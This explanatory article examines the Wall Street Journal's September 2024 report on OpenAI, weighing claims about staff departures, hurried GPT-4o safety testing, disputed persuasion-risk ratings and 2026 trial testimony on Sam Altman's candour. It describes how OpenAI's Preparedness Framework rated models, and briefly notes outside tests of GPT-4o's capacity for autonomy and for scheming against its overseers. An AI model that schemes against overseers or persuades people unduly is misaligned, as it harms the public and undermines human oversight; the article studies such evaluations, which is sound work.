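# The Wall Street Journal's September 2024 report "Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart"

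## What the report said and when it appeared

"Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart" is a news article about OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Deepa Seetharaman wrote it, and the Wall Street Journal published it on 27 September 2024, two days after OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, resigned. Drawing on accounts from current and former employees, Seetharaman described a company under strain as it turned from a research laboratory into a business. She wrote that senior people were leaving, staff were rushing products and safety tests, executives were fighting, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was little involved in daily work. OpenAI disputed this account.

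### OpenAI up to September 2024

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research group, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from its backers. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The most impressive AI systems turned out to need enormous computing power, and in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, that could raise billions from investors.

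The plan that surfaced in September 2024 would have undone most of that arm's original terms. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, which was 100 times the investment for the first round. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole structure. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees at the time and planned to work "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

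ChatGPT, released in late 2022, ended that last intention. Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) reported that the chatbot had more than 200 million weekly users by September 2024, and that investors who had valued the company at $14 billion in 2021 were discussing $150 billion. Estimates of its staff differ. Meyer and Goldman (2024), in *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention*, counted at least 3,500 from LinkedIn profiles, compared with about 750 in November 2023. Five days later, also in Fortune, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a figure close to 1,800 in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*. On either count, the staff had more than doubled in ten months, and many of the newcomers worked in sales, product management and similar jobs.

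The nonprofit board had tried to use its power over the company in November 2023. On the 17th it dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and several directors resigned.

Ten months on, Wednesday 25 September 2024 brought three resignations in one day. Murati told Altman in the morning and the public a few hours later. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced that they were going too. Altman told staff that the three had decided independently and amicably, and conceded that so abrupt a change was not natural. On the same day Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a plan to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation, a kind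 of company that pursues social aims alongside profit. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and lose control, the cap on investors' returns would go, and Altman would hold shares for the first time. (In the version that OpenAI eventually completed, in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out.)

Seetharaman's article came out while OpenAI was trying to close a funding round of about $6.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation. The company had a lot to lose from the article, so it had a reason to play down any strain. People who disliked the restructuring also had a motive to talk to a reporter.

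### The claims, and what kind of claims they are

The Journal's own page was inaccessible, so this account relies on other outlets' descriptions of the article. Two of them appeared the same day. Slashdot, a technology news site, published a two-paragraph summary under the Journal's headline, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024). Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, quoted a few phrases from Seetharaman's article.

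Slashdot's summary begins with the claim that more than 20 researchers and executives had left during the year. This is the only claim on the list that anyone could check against a staff roster, and other reporting makes it plausible. Besides the three who left on 25 September, the cofounders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman had left, as had Jan Leike, who had led safety research with Sutskever. A month before the Journal's article, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) had left.

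Twenty people is a small share of a staff of well over a thousand, so the seniority of those who left is better evidence than their number that the company was being torn apart. *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that, of the four OpenAI leaders in a March 2023 picture, only Altman was still at work. Murati and Sutskever had left, and Greg Brockman, the president, was on leave. Meyer and Goldman counted two of the 11 founders still working there full-time.

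The complaint that OpenAI rushed announcements and safety tests rests on anonymous testimony, which Slashdot attributes to employees. Transformer adds the main example, GPT-4o, a model for text, images and audio that OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024. On this account, its safety testing was so hurried that staff learned only after the launch that it was more persuasive than the company's internal standards allowed. OpenAI denies this. Kahn and colleagues wrote that multiple sources had independently confirmed aspects of the Journal's timeline to Fortune. This supports the Journal's report, but somewhat less than it might seem to, since both newsrooms were calling the same fairly small group of insiders and neither named its sources.

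The complaint about announcements is easier for outsiders to check, at least in part. Business Insider reported in mid-2024 that OpenAI had run into trouble with its new voice feature and still had no release date for Sora, a video generator it had first shown in February.

Slashdot's summary ties the haste to a worry that OpenAI was losing its technological edge. *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024), published two and a half weeks after the Journal's article, summarised an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's company xAI had equalled GPT-4o, or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks. The worry was therefore mostly right about GPT-4o, the model most people were using, but wrong about o1, which OpenAI had released on 12 September and which kept it ahead in reasoning.

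In a line quoted by Transformer, Seetharaman described "chaos and infighting among executives worthy of a soap opera". The comparison is Seetharaman's own and can't be verified. It is best read as a reporter's summary of what sources described. Some conflict is on the record, however. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the two founders still working at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he and Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". Compute is the processing power that research teams compete for.

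Transformer also quotes the report as saying that Altman had been "largely detached from the day-to-day". Slashdot's summary connects this with his promotional work around the world. The claim mixes testimony with judgement. Kahn and colleagues also said Altman had concentrated on speeches, governments, partnerships and fundraising and left technical matters to others, but they reported that he insisted on releasing o1 quickly, over the objections of many of Murati's teams. Staff may find it harder to work under an executive who is absent from daily management but still decides launch dates than under one who is simply absent. After the resignations, Altman told staff that he would oversee the technical side personally for the time being, which is consistent with his having left it to others before.

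Seetharaman also reported a fear that OpenAI would collapse after Sutskever left in May. Only the people who held that fear can confirm it. OpenAI did not collapse, and within four months it had released o1 and was negotiating the largest valuation in its history.

The report's main claim, stated in its headline, is that becoming a real business was tearing OpenAI apart. This is the reporter's judgement and the hardest claim to establish, because it is about causes. According to Slashdot's summary, the reasoning was that new executives, the funding drive and a conventional business model had alienated longtime staff, who feared that the company was abandoning its founding principles. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned in May, raised a similar concern under her own name. She wrote that the nonprofit's control and the profit cap were part of why she had joined, and that removing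 them looked like a step in the wrong direction.

Other explanations also appeared that week. Altman said the restructuring had not caused the three executives' exits. Transformer cited reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that attributed the exits partly to burnout and turf wars, though a spokesperson for Murati denied that burnout was a factor. Quarrels over rank and computing power can also happen in a nonprofit. The growth of the business surely made them worse, but the accounts of the article do not single it out as the cause.

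OpenAI responded mildly to such reporting. When Kahn and colleagues reported much of the same material in Fortune on 1 October, a spokesperson told them that the company disagreed with many of their characterizations, and that going from an unknown research lab to a global company with hundreds of millions of users in two years "requires growth and adaptation". In that statement, the spokesperson named no particular error and partly conceded that the change had been hard. OpenAI's specific denials to Fortune concerned only the testing of GPT-4o and the suggestion that Brockman had not chosen to take leave.

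### Can a company be too hasty and falling behind?

Aaron Klein objected that a company cannot be both moving too fast and falling behind, as two of these complaints claimed. His objection has some merit, since if OpenAI was cutting corners to release products, one would expect it to be gaining on more careful rivals.

The complaints that OpenAI launched too hastily and that it fell behind its rivals can both be true. The first depends on whether the company allowed enough time for testing, and the second on whether its rivals improved faster than it did. OpenAI could have halved its testing time and still lost ground to a competitor with better researchers, more computing power or fewer quarrels.

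In practice they probably are linked, but in the opposite direction to the one that would support Klein's objection. A company that fears losing its lead has a motive to hurry, and Kahn and colleagues reported that this happened with GPT-4o. Google was due to open its developer conference on 14 May 2024, and OpenAI knew that a rival model with similar abilities was coming. It scheduled its own event for 13 May so that nobody could say Google was pulling ahead. According to one source, Altman also wanted o1 released quickly, largely to prove to investors that OpenAI was still in the lead. OpenAI rejects this account and says that only its internal safety and readiness processes set its release dates. The sources are anonymous, so the motive remains unproven, but the two May dates are public and consistent with it.

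OpenAI had also worried about competitive pressure long before anyone accused it of giving in to it. In its charter, the company wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The charter was concerned with the last stage before AGI, and GPT-4o was a much more ordinary product, but the reasoning that pressure from rivals reduces the time for precautions applies to both.

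Rushing can also weaken a company's competitive position. According to Fortune's source, OpenAI launched o1 while the team that makes a trained model more helpful and safer was still working on it, though the company normally finishes that work before a release. OpenAI also showed Sora in February without a release date, which gave competitors months to respond. These examples show how rushing could slow OpenAI down, but they are weak evidence that it did.

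Klein's point holds only for remedies. More time to test GPT-4o would have delayed its launch and left Google that week in May to itself. OpenAI could not both test for longer and gain a bigger lead, and Kahn and colleagues found employees on each side. Safety staff wanted more time, while some other employees were glad when colleagues they thought too reluctant to release anything left. An article based on interviews with many current and former employees will include both complaints. Both can be accurate even if Altman could not have satisfied everyone who made them.

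## The safety testing of GPT-4o: press accounts and OpenAI's documents

The claim about GPT-4o is the easiest in the Journal's report to check against documents, because OpenAI had published some of its test results and the standard that the model supposedly exceeded. These documents narrow the dispute considerably but don't settle it.

### The rule for releasing a model

The standard comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy for catastrophic risks, which the company defined as risks of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of death or severe harm to many people. OpenAI would test its models in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. In each category, testers would rate versions of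 the model with and without safeguards as low, medium, high or critical risk. In both cases they would look for the worst the model could do, for instance by training a version specifically for the misuse being tested.

The highest of the four ratings became the model's overall rating. OpenAI could release a model only if that rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or low.

OpenAI sets a model's overall rating at its highest rating in any category. It rated GPT-4o low in three of the four categories, so the overall rating depended on the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI could release the model if persuasion was rated medium, but if it was rated high, OpenAI had to hold the model back until safeguards brought that rating down to medium.

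A low rating for persuasion meant that a model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. Medium meant "comparable persuasive effectiveness to typical human-written content", such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. High meant effectiveness "empirically comparable" to that of "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI did not define that phrase but said such a model could dramatically affect elections. Critical meant that a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

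A tester can compare a chatbot with an opinion piece by showing each to a group of people and measuring how far their views move, but it is much less clear what experiment would compare a chatbot with a country-wide change agent. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the policy existed but objected that it was very vague in several places and relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit.

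Under the policy, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides with or without the group's advice, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI worked through a hypothetical case in which a model that has just finished training receives a high rating for persuasion. The testers report the rating, the advisory group accepts it, and the leadership agrees to hold the model back. Staff then add safeguards, keep testing, and get an outside audit before release. OpenAI gave no example of a high rating for a model already in public use, and mentioned pausing deployment only as a last resort.

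### A week of tests, or nine days

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the policy. In July 2024, two months before the Journal's article, three anonymous people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints.

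The best evidence that the final tests took a single week comes from OpenAI itself. A representative of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post the same figure. The representative said a week was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its whole approach. The remaining disagreement is over whether the tests were too short.

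The representative had a reasonable case. The team knew in April that time would be tight, and it agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed for a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

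That fallback makes the party look less damning. OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests showed, and even the dismayed employees expected the new version to pass. But the fallback could help only with problems that testers found before the launch. It also gave no extra time to the Safety Advisory Group, which had to judge the results in whatever time was left.

Kahn and colleagues, writing in Fortune four days after the Journal's article, gave a harsher account. Their source said that the teams had only nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the deadline. A week and nine days may well be the same period counted differently. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had not entirely completed or verified its safety testing by the launch, and relied on the safety team's preliminary assessment that the model was safe. This is hard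 to reconcile with the representative's statement that a week was sufficient, unless the remaining work was minor.

OpenAI's launch post, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), now carries a scorecard marked as updated on 8 May, five days before the launch, with persuasion rated medium. That date is compatible with two timelines. If the nine days ran up to the launch on 13 May, OpenAI had a rating about halfway through them, which fits Fortune's description of a preliminary assessment. If testing had finished by 8 May, the advisory group had several days for its review.

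Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, according to Fortune's source. She had sometimes delayed a model's release at the request of safety teams, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she told the safety staff that the date could not move. In May OpenAI released GPT-4o with only text and image inputs and text outputs, and wrote that it would spend the coming weeks and months on the engineering and safety work that the other features needed. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, cited the delay to those features to the Post as evidence that the company "didn't cut corners", while admitting that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The delay counts in OpenAI's favour, except on persuasion, because the text version, which was released on time, had the higher persuasion rating.

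### The persuasion scores after the launch

None of the Post's sources mentioned a breach of the persuasion standard. The claim that staff discovered one after the launch first appeared in the Journal's September article.

Fortune's version is more tentative, describing one researcher's view that GPT-4o might have broken the standard rather than an established breach. Kahn and colleagues reported that after the launch, a safety researcher discovered that the model "seemed to exceed" the threshold for persuasion and told others in the company that it "might" present a high risk.

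Fortune independently confirmed the Journal's timeline but may not have confirmed this point. Kahn and colleagues did not say which parts their sources had confirmed, and they attributed the researcher's finding to a single source, apparently the person who described the nine days. That person may also have spoken to the Journal.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" and had determined that GPT-4o was safe to deploy with a medium rating for persuasion. The spokesperson said that higher ratings found after the rollout resulted from a methodological flaw in those tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. This response is the most useful confirmation that tests after the launch gave higher ratings, though OpenAI disputes that those ratings were right.

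OpenAI may well be right about the flaw, since persuasion experiments are easy to get wrong. Their results depend on who takes part, which topics they discuss and what human material the testers use for comparison. But Fortune did not explain what the flaw was, and OpenAI did not mention the higher ratings or a faulty test in the persuasion section of its August 2024 system card. An outsider would need the design and scores of the later tests to judge between the company's explanation and the researcher's reported view.

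The spokesperson also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is fairly good evidence against some dangers but poor evidence against undue persuasion, because people whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief don't usually know it and so don't report it. Finding such an effect requires an experiment with a comparison group, which OpenAI had run.

### The August system card

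OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, reports the results of those experiments. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion before safeguards. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, the model's text rated just above the line between low and medium, and its voice rated low.

In the text study, participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked with a chatbot about political topics, including abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. OpenAI compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the human articles in three of 12 comparisons, and was not more persuasive overall. If "more persuasive" just means a larger effect, the human articles did better, since two equally persuasive sources would each lead in about six comparisons. Professional writing is also a higher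 standard than the "typical" human writing in the definition of medium risk.

The voice study had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe for one party. They listened to a recorded clip or held a spoken conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker, and OpenAI measured the shift in their preference between hypothetical parties. It asked them again a week later. The web version of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gives the sizes of the effects:

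| | Immediate effect | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Audio clip by a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations, and its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. Most of the effect had disappeared after a week for both the humans and the model.

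These results put GPT-4o well short of a high rating, since a model at "borderline medium" would have to cross the whole medium band to reach high. A gap that wide suggests that the later tests measured something quite different, or that one set of tests was badly wrong. OpenAI says the later set was wrong, and the published figures make this plausible. They can't prove it, because they come either from the tests that the researcher's finding called into question or from others that OpenAI chose to publish.

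The voice figures have even less bearing on the decision in May, when the public could not yet use GPT-4o's new voice features. A study with a follow-up after a week would also hardly have fitted into nine days of testing. OpenAI wrote that it had "updated the study methodology" for voice, but it did not say that it was correcting a mistake, and there is no good reason to assume that this is the flaw the spokesperson meant.

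The card describes months of safety work on GPT-4o, whereas the press accounts can leave the impression that it got only nine days. According to OpenAI, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults, worked on successive versions from early March to late June. Ten started on early versions, and by the later phases there were 65. OpenAI also ran its Preparedness tests throughout development, with "a final sweep" before the launch. The week or nine days in the press accounts is presumably that sweep.

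Red teaming is no substitute for the Preparedness tests, which produce the ratings that decide a release. Red teamers explore the model and mostly find particular failures, such as the model repeating conspiracy theories aloud. They focused mainly on GPT-4o's new speech features and continued for six weeks after the text version was public. The Preparedness testers had the final version, which matters most, for only a few days. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, also tested GPT-4o, but only after the text version had come out. They assessed its ability to act autonomously and to scheme against its overseers, but not its ability to persuade, and found no cause for alarm.

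The GPT-4o system card came out almost three months after the launch, so it is good evidence of OpenAI's settled view in August and the figures behind it, but much weaker evidence of what the company knew on 13 May. OpenAI did not say in the card which of the persuasion results were ready by then, or how complete the advisory group's review had been. It is also unclear why the card lacks the higher ratings, since no press account gives a date for the researcher's discovery. OpenAI may have left out results it had already dismissed, or the results may have come after the card.

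### Did OpenAI find the model too risky?

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, read the Journal's report as saying that OpenAI had found GPT-4o too risky after releasing it. He has the timing right, since OpenAI agrees that the higher ratings came after the rollout. "Too risky" would also be a fair description of a model with a high rating, because OpenAI's own rule was not to release a model that still had that rating after safeguards.

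The phrase "OpenAI found" is unsupported. According to Fortune, one researcher thought the rating might be high. Under the framework, a researcher's view becomes the company's finding only after the advisory group reviews it and the leadership accepts it, and there is no evidence that either happened. It would be more accurate to say that tests after the release produced a rating which, if valid, could have barred the release, and that OpenAI rejected the rating as invalid.

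In fairness to Lovely, the procedure makes the stronger version of the claim almost impossible to establish. The leaders who set the launch date also had the final say on the rating, subject only to the board. Even if they had been wrong to dismiss the researcher's result, the official rating would still be medium. The lack of an official finding is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive GPT-4o was.

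OpenAI's later system card for o1 gives the company slight support. It reports that o1, a more capable model, was also rated medium for persuasion, with arguments about as persuasive as human writing but not better than the top human writers. If GPT-4o had really deserved a high rating, o1 would probably have received one too. But OpenAI graded both models itself, and a test that underrated one could underrate the other. The question has not come up again in this form because OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025, a change announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

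### The launch of o1

The preparedness representative told the Post that after GPT-4o the team had said "Let's not do it again", and Held said that OpenAI had committed to allow more time in future. The next big launch, o1, came on 12 September 2024, about two months after that promise was published.

Kahn and colleagues reported that the staff who objected to Altman's quick launch of o1 thought that its performance was too inconsistent, that it was not safe enough to release, or that it was not yet a finished product. This account rests largely on one anonymous source, and Fortune did not say how long the tests lasted, so it does not show whether OpenAI had kept its promise. OpenAI did limit the release to a less capable "preview" and a small version for mathematics and coding.

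In reply, OpenAI supplied a statement from two members of its board's safety committee: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" at every step and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. Kolter and Nakasone oversaw the company's safety work and had reputations to protect, so their statement carries more weight than a spokesperson's would, but they gave no details an outsider could check. The statement, as Fortune quoted it, also doesn't address half of the complaint, because the framework covers only catastrophic risks. A model can rate medium or lower in all four categories even if it is erratic and unfinished and its own developers object to its release.

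## Departures and Altman's management: press accounts and sworn testimony

Barret Zoph ran the team that was still refining o1 when OpenAI released it, and he resigned 13 days later. In his farewell to colleagues, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reprinted, he called leaving a personal decision about "how I want to evolve the next phase of my career" and wrote that he was very optimistic about OpenAI. He did not link his resignation to the release. Most of the senior people who left in 2024 gave reasons like Zoph's. Whether the Journal is right that the turn to business was driving them out depends partly on how far their explanations can be believed.

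### The reasons they gave

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, announced his exit on 14 May, the day after the GPT-4o launch. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and, according to Kahn and colleagues, never came back to work after Altman's return. But in his farewell, quoted by Fortune (2024), he called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and endorsed its leaders, including Altman. He said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally, which turned out to be the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

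The Journal reported that OpenAI then tried to bring Sutskever back, but later dropped the effort. Kahn and colleagues described his exit without mentioning this, so the account rests on the Journal's sources. If the report is right, people at OpenAI thought losing Sutskever was worse than having him work under Altman again, which fits the fear of collapse that Seetharaman described. It would also mean his absence that September was partly OpenAI's choice.

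Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team with Sutskever, resigned the same week and was the only senior leaver discussed here who publicly blamed the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He went to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.

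Leike may also have had a more concrete grievance, over computing power. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the superalignment team, whose job was to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware.

John Schulman, another cofounder, left for Anthropic in August. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quoted his note, in which he said he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and return to "hands-on technical work". He said he was not leaving because of a lack of support. Fortune (2025), citing two anonymous sources, reported that within about six months he had left Anthropic and joined Murati's new company. This makes it harder to read his exit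 from OpenAI as a protest, since someone who had moved mainly to find a more safety-minded laboratory would probably have stayed longer.

Greg Brockman, the president, announced a sabbatical at about the same time as Schulman's exit. He wrote that it was his "first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI 9 years ago", as Capital Brief reported, and that there was still a safe AGI to build. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that Brockman had no fixed portfolio and threw himself into other people's projects, sometimes uninvited and at the last minute. They said he messaged staff at all hours and pushed them to work at his pace, and that Murati often had to rein him in or calm the people he had upset. One source said that Brockman was "voluntold" to take leave, and the Journal reported that Altman had met him and told him to take time off.

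OpenAI replied that the decision was entirely Brockman's and that he would return at the end of the year. The two versions conflict less than they appear to, since an employee can accept a suggestion from the chief executive and still truthfully call the decision his own. Brockman remained with the company and testified as its president in 2026.

Murati wrote on 25 September that she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration", and thanked Altman and Brockman for trusting her to lead the technical organisation. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, wrote that after eight years it was time for a break and there was no better capstone to his work than shipping o1. Altman told staff that OpenAI was announcing the three exits together because of the timing of Murati's decision. He said she had chosen to leave suddenly because there is never a good time, a slower exit would have leaked,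 and she wanted to go while the company was doing well.

None of this is strong evidence of why they left. People rarely criticise an employer in a farewell note, and OpenAI's staff had another reason to be careful, since Kahn and colleagues' sources asked for anonymity for fear of breaching nondisclosure clauses in their employment or exit agreements. Leike's complaint deserves more weight than the compliments because he had more to lose by making it.

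### A larger and more commercial staff

Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees when Altman was ousted in November 2023 and nearly 1,800 ten months later, so more than half the staff would have been new even if nobody had left. Many of the newcomers had commercial jobs, and many came from big technology companies or ordinary fast-growing start-ups, whereas OpenAI had once recruited mostly from the small field of AI research. One source said there were now fewer "conversations about research, more conversations about product or deployment into society".

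The employees who were glad to see their more cautious colleagues go told Fortune that they hoped for fewer internal conflicts. This is a reason for caution about the claim that OpenAI was being torn apart, since losing the people who built a company, and much of what they cared about, can make it calmer.

### Did they leave over the mission?

There is good evidence that safety staff left because of a conflict over OpenAI's mission. Leike cited such a conflict, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, said he had resigned in protest after losing confidence in the company. Gretchen Krueger publicly opposed the plan to end the nonprofit's control, though only months after resigning. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left within six months while the company as a whole was growing very fast, a loss that ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain.

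Commercial pressure is a much weaker explanation for the departures of the three executives who left in September. Zoph had built the team that turned trained models into usable products, including ChatGPT. McGrew said his proudest moment was a product launch. Murati had presented GPT-4o to the public and refused to move the launch date. They may have disliked the pace or the people, but it seems unlikely that they were researchers driven away by commerce.

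Burnout is the obvious alternative explanation for the departures. Altman called leading OpenAI "all-consuming" and "relentless" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*), and McGrew said he needed a break. Murati's spokesperson denied that burnout, the rush to release models, or management headaches had led her to leave. The spokesperson said Murati had worked closely with her teams and, "coming off big wins, felt it was the right time to step away".

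There is also evidence of turf wars. Wojciech Zaremba had publicly described his fight with Zoph over computing power, and Murati had spent months managing the friction around Brockman. Some of Altman's supporters also thought Murati should have warned him before his ouster. At a staff meeting on the day he was dismissed, the other executives said they had learned of it only from the announcement, but Murati said the board had told her 12 hours earlier. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that she had raised concerns about his leadership with him and later with the board. Murati denied having approached the board to get him fired, but said she had given feedback when directors contacted her. Kahn and colleagues' sources could offer only staff speculation that Altman now considered her disloyal, a plausible guess that has nothing to do with the nonprofit's mission.

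None of these people mentioned pay, but that is weak evidence that it didn't matter. Investors were then offering very large sums to people who had held senior jobs at OpenAI. Hetzner noted that Sutskever's start-up had raised $1 billion, or about $100 million per employee. Sutskever and Murati both founded companies after leaving. The money available must have made that easier, but it doesn't explain why either of them wanted to leave.

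The day before the Journal's article appeared, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, warned in *The OpenAI Pastiche Edition* (2024) that "not everything that happens inside a company is fodder for the narrative you're pushing". He granted that Murati's exit looked like drama of some kind, because she had told Altman only hours before everyone else heard. But he thought McGrew's and Zoph's exits needed no special explanation, since senior people in Silicon Valley change jobs constantly and working at OpenAI was surely a grind. He also suggested that OpenAI might have come to see AGI as a problem of engineering, business and politics, with the main scientific breakthroughs already made or in sight, and that scientists might reasonably not want to lead that kind of work. He offered this only as one of many explanations that would fit the facts.

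He was right about the September exits. Without evidence of what the three were thinking, nobody outside could tell whether they left in protest or for their careers. But his own suggestion is closer to the Journal's thesis than he seems to have intended. If researchers left because building data centres and striking deals had replaced science, then OpenAI lost them by becoming a business, even if nobody betrayed the mission. That weaker claim is enough to support the Journal's headline.

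### What the witnesses said in 2026

Altman's note to staff of 25 September 2024 partly supports the Journal's complaint that he was detached from daily work. He wrote that for the past year or so he had spent most of his time "on the non-technical parts of our organization". A chief executive may well look absent to a researcher while he is raising money and meeting governments for the company.

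Altman's former colleagues made a different complaint under oath. Elon Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company, and the case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk wanted Altman removed and $150 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also owned a competitor, xAI, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to present Altman as dishonest.

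On 6 May the court played Murati's recorded testimony. Reuters reported that she was concerned Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She said he was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. She agreed that he had undermined her as technology chief and pitted executives against one another. When a lawyer asked about his candour and honesty with her by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a reporter's post from the court quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

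Yet Murati had wanted Altman to stay. She pressed the directors to explain why they had dismissed him, and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to AIChief's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, a repost of a Verge report, she said her criticism of him was entirely about management. Similarly, 80,000 Hours, which makes a podcast about AI and other global problems, observed soon after the ouster that nearly everyone involved insisted the quarrel was not about any particular disagreement over safety or strategy.

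Part of Murati's testimony concerned safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed risky releases. She did not believe he was telling the truth, and said she made sure the model went through the safety board. Gizmodo's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, citing the New Yorker, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, not GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the Journal's report. The dates also rule out GPT-4o, because Sutskever described the same episode in a memo to OpenAI's board before it dismissed Altman in 2023, six months before the company announced GPT-4o. Her testimony is therefore evidence about Altman's candour over a 2023 safety review, not about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

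Sutskever's 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the ouster. He said he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he was trying to save the company from destruction.

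OpenAI's lawyer had already weakened the memo as evidence in a deposition on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Sutskever saying that most or perhaps all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He said he had believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

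Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified by video that the board had acted because of "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that she described the pattern as involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She traced the decision to when Sutskever confided his concerns to her.

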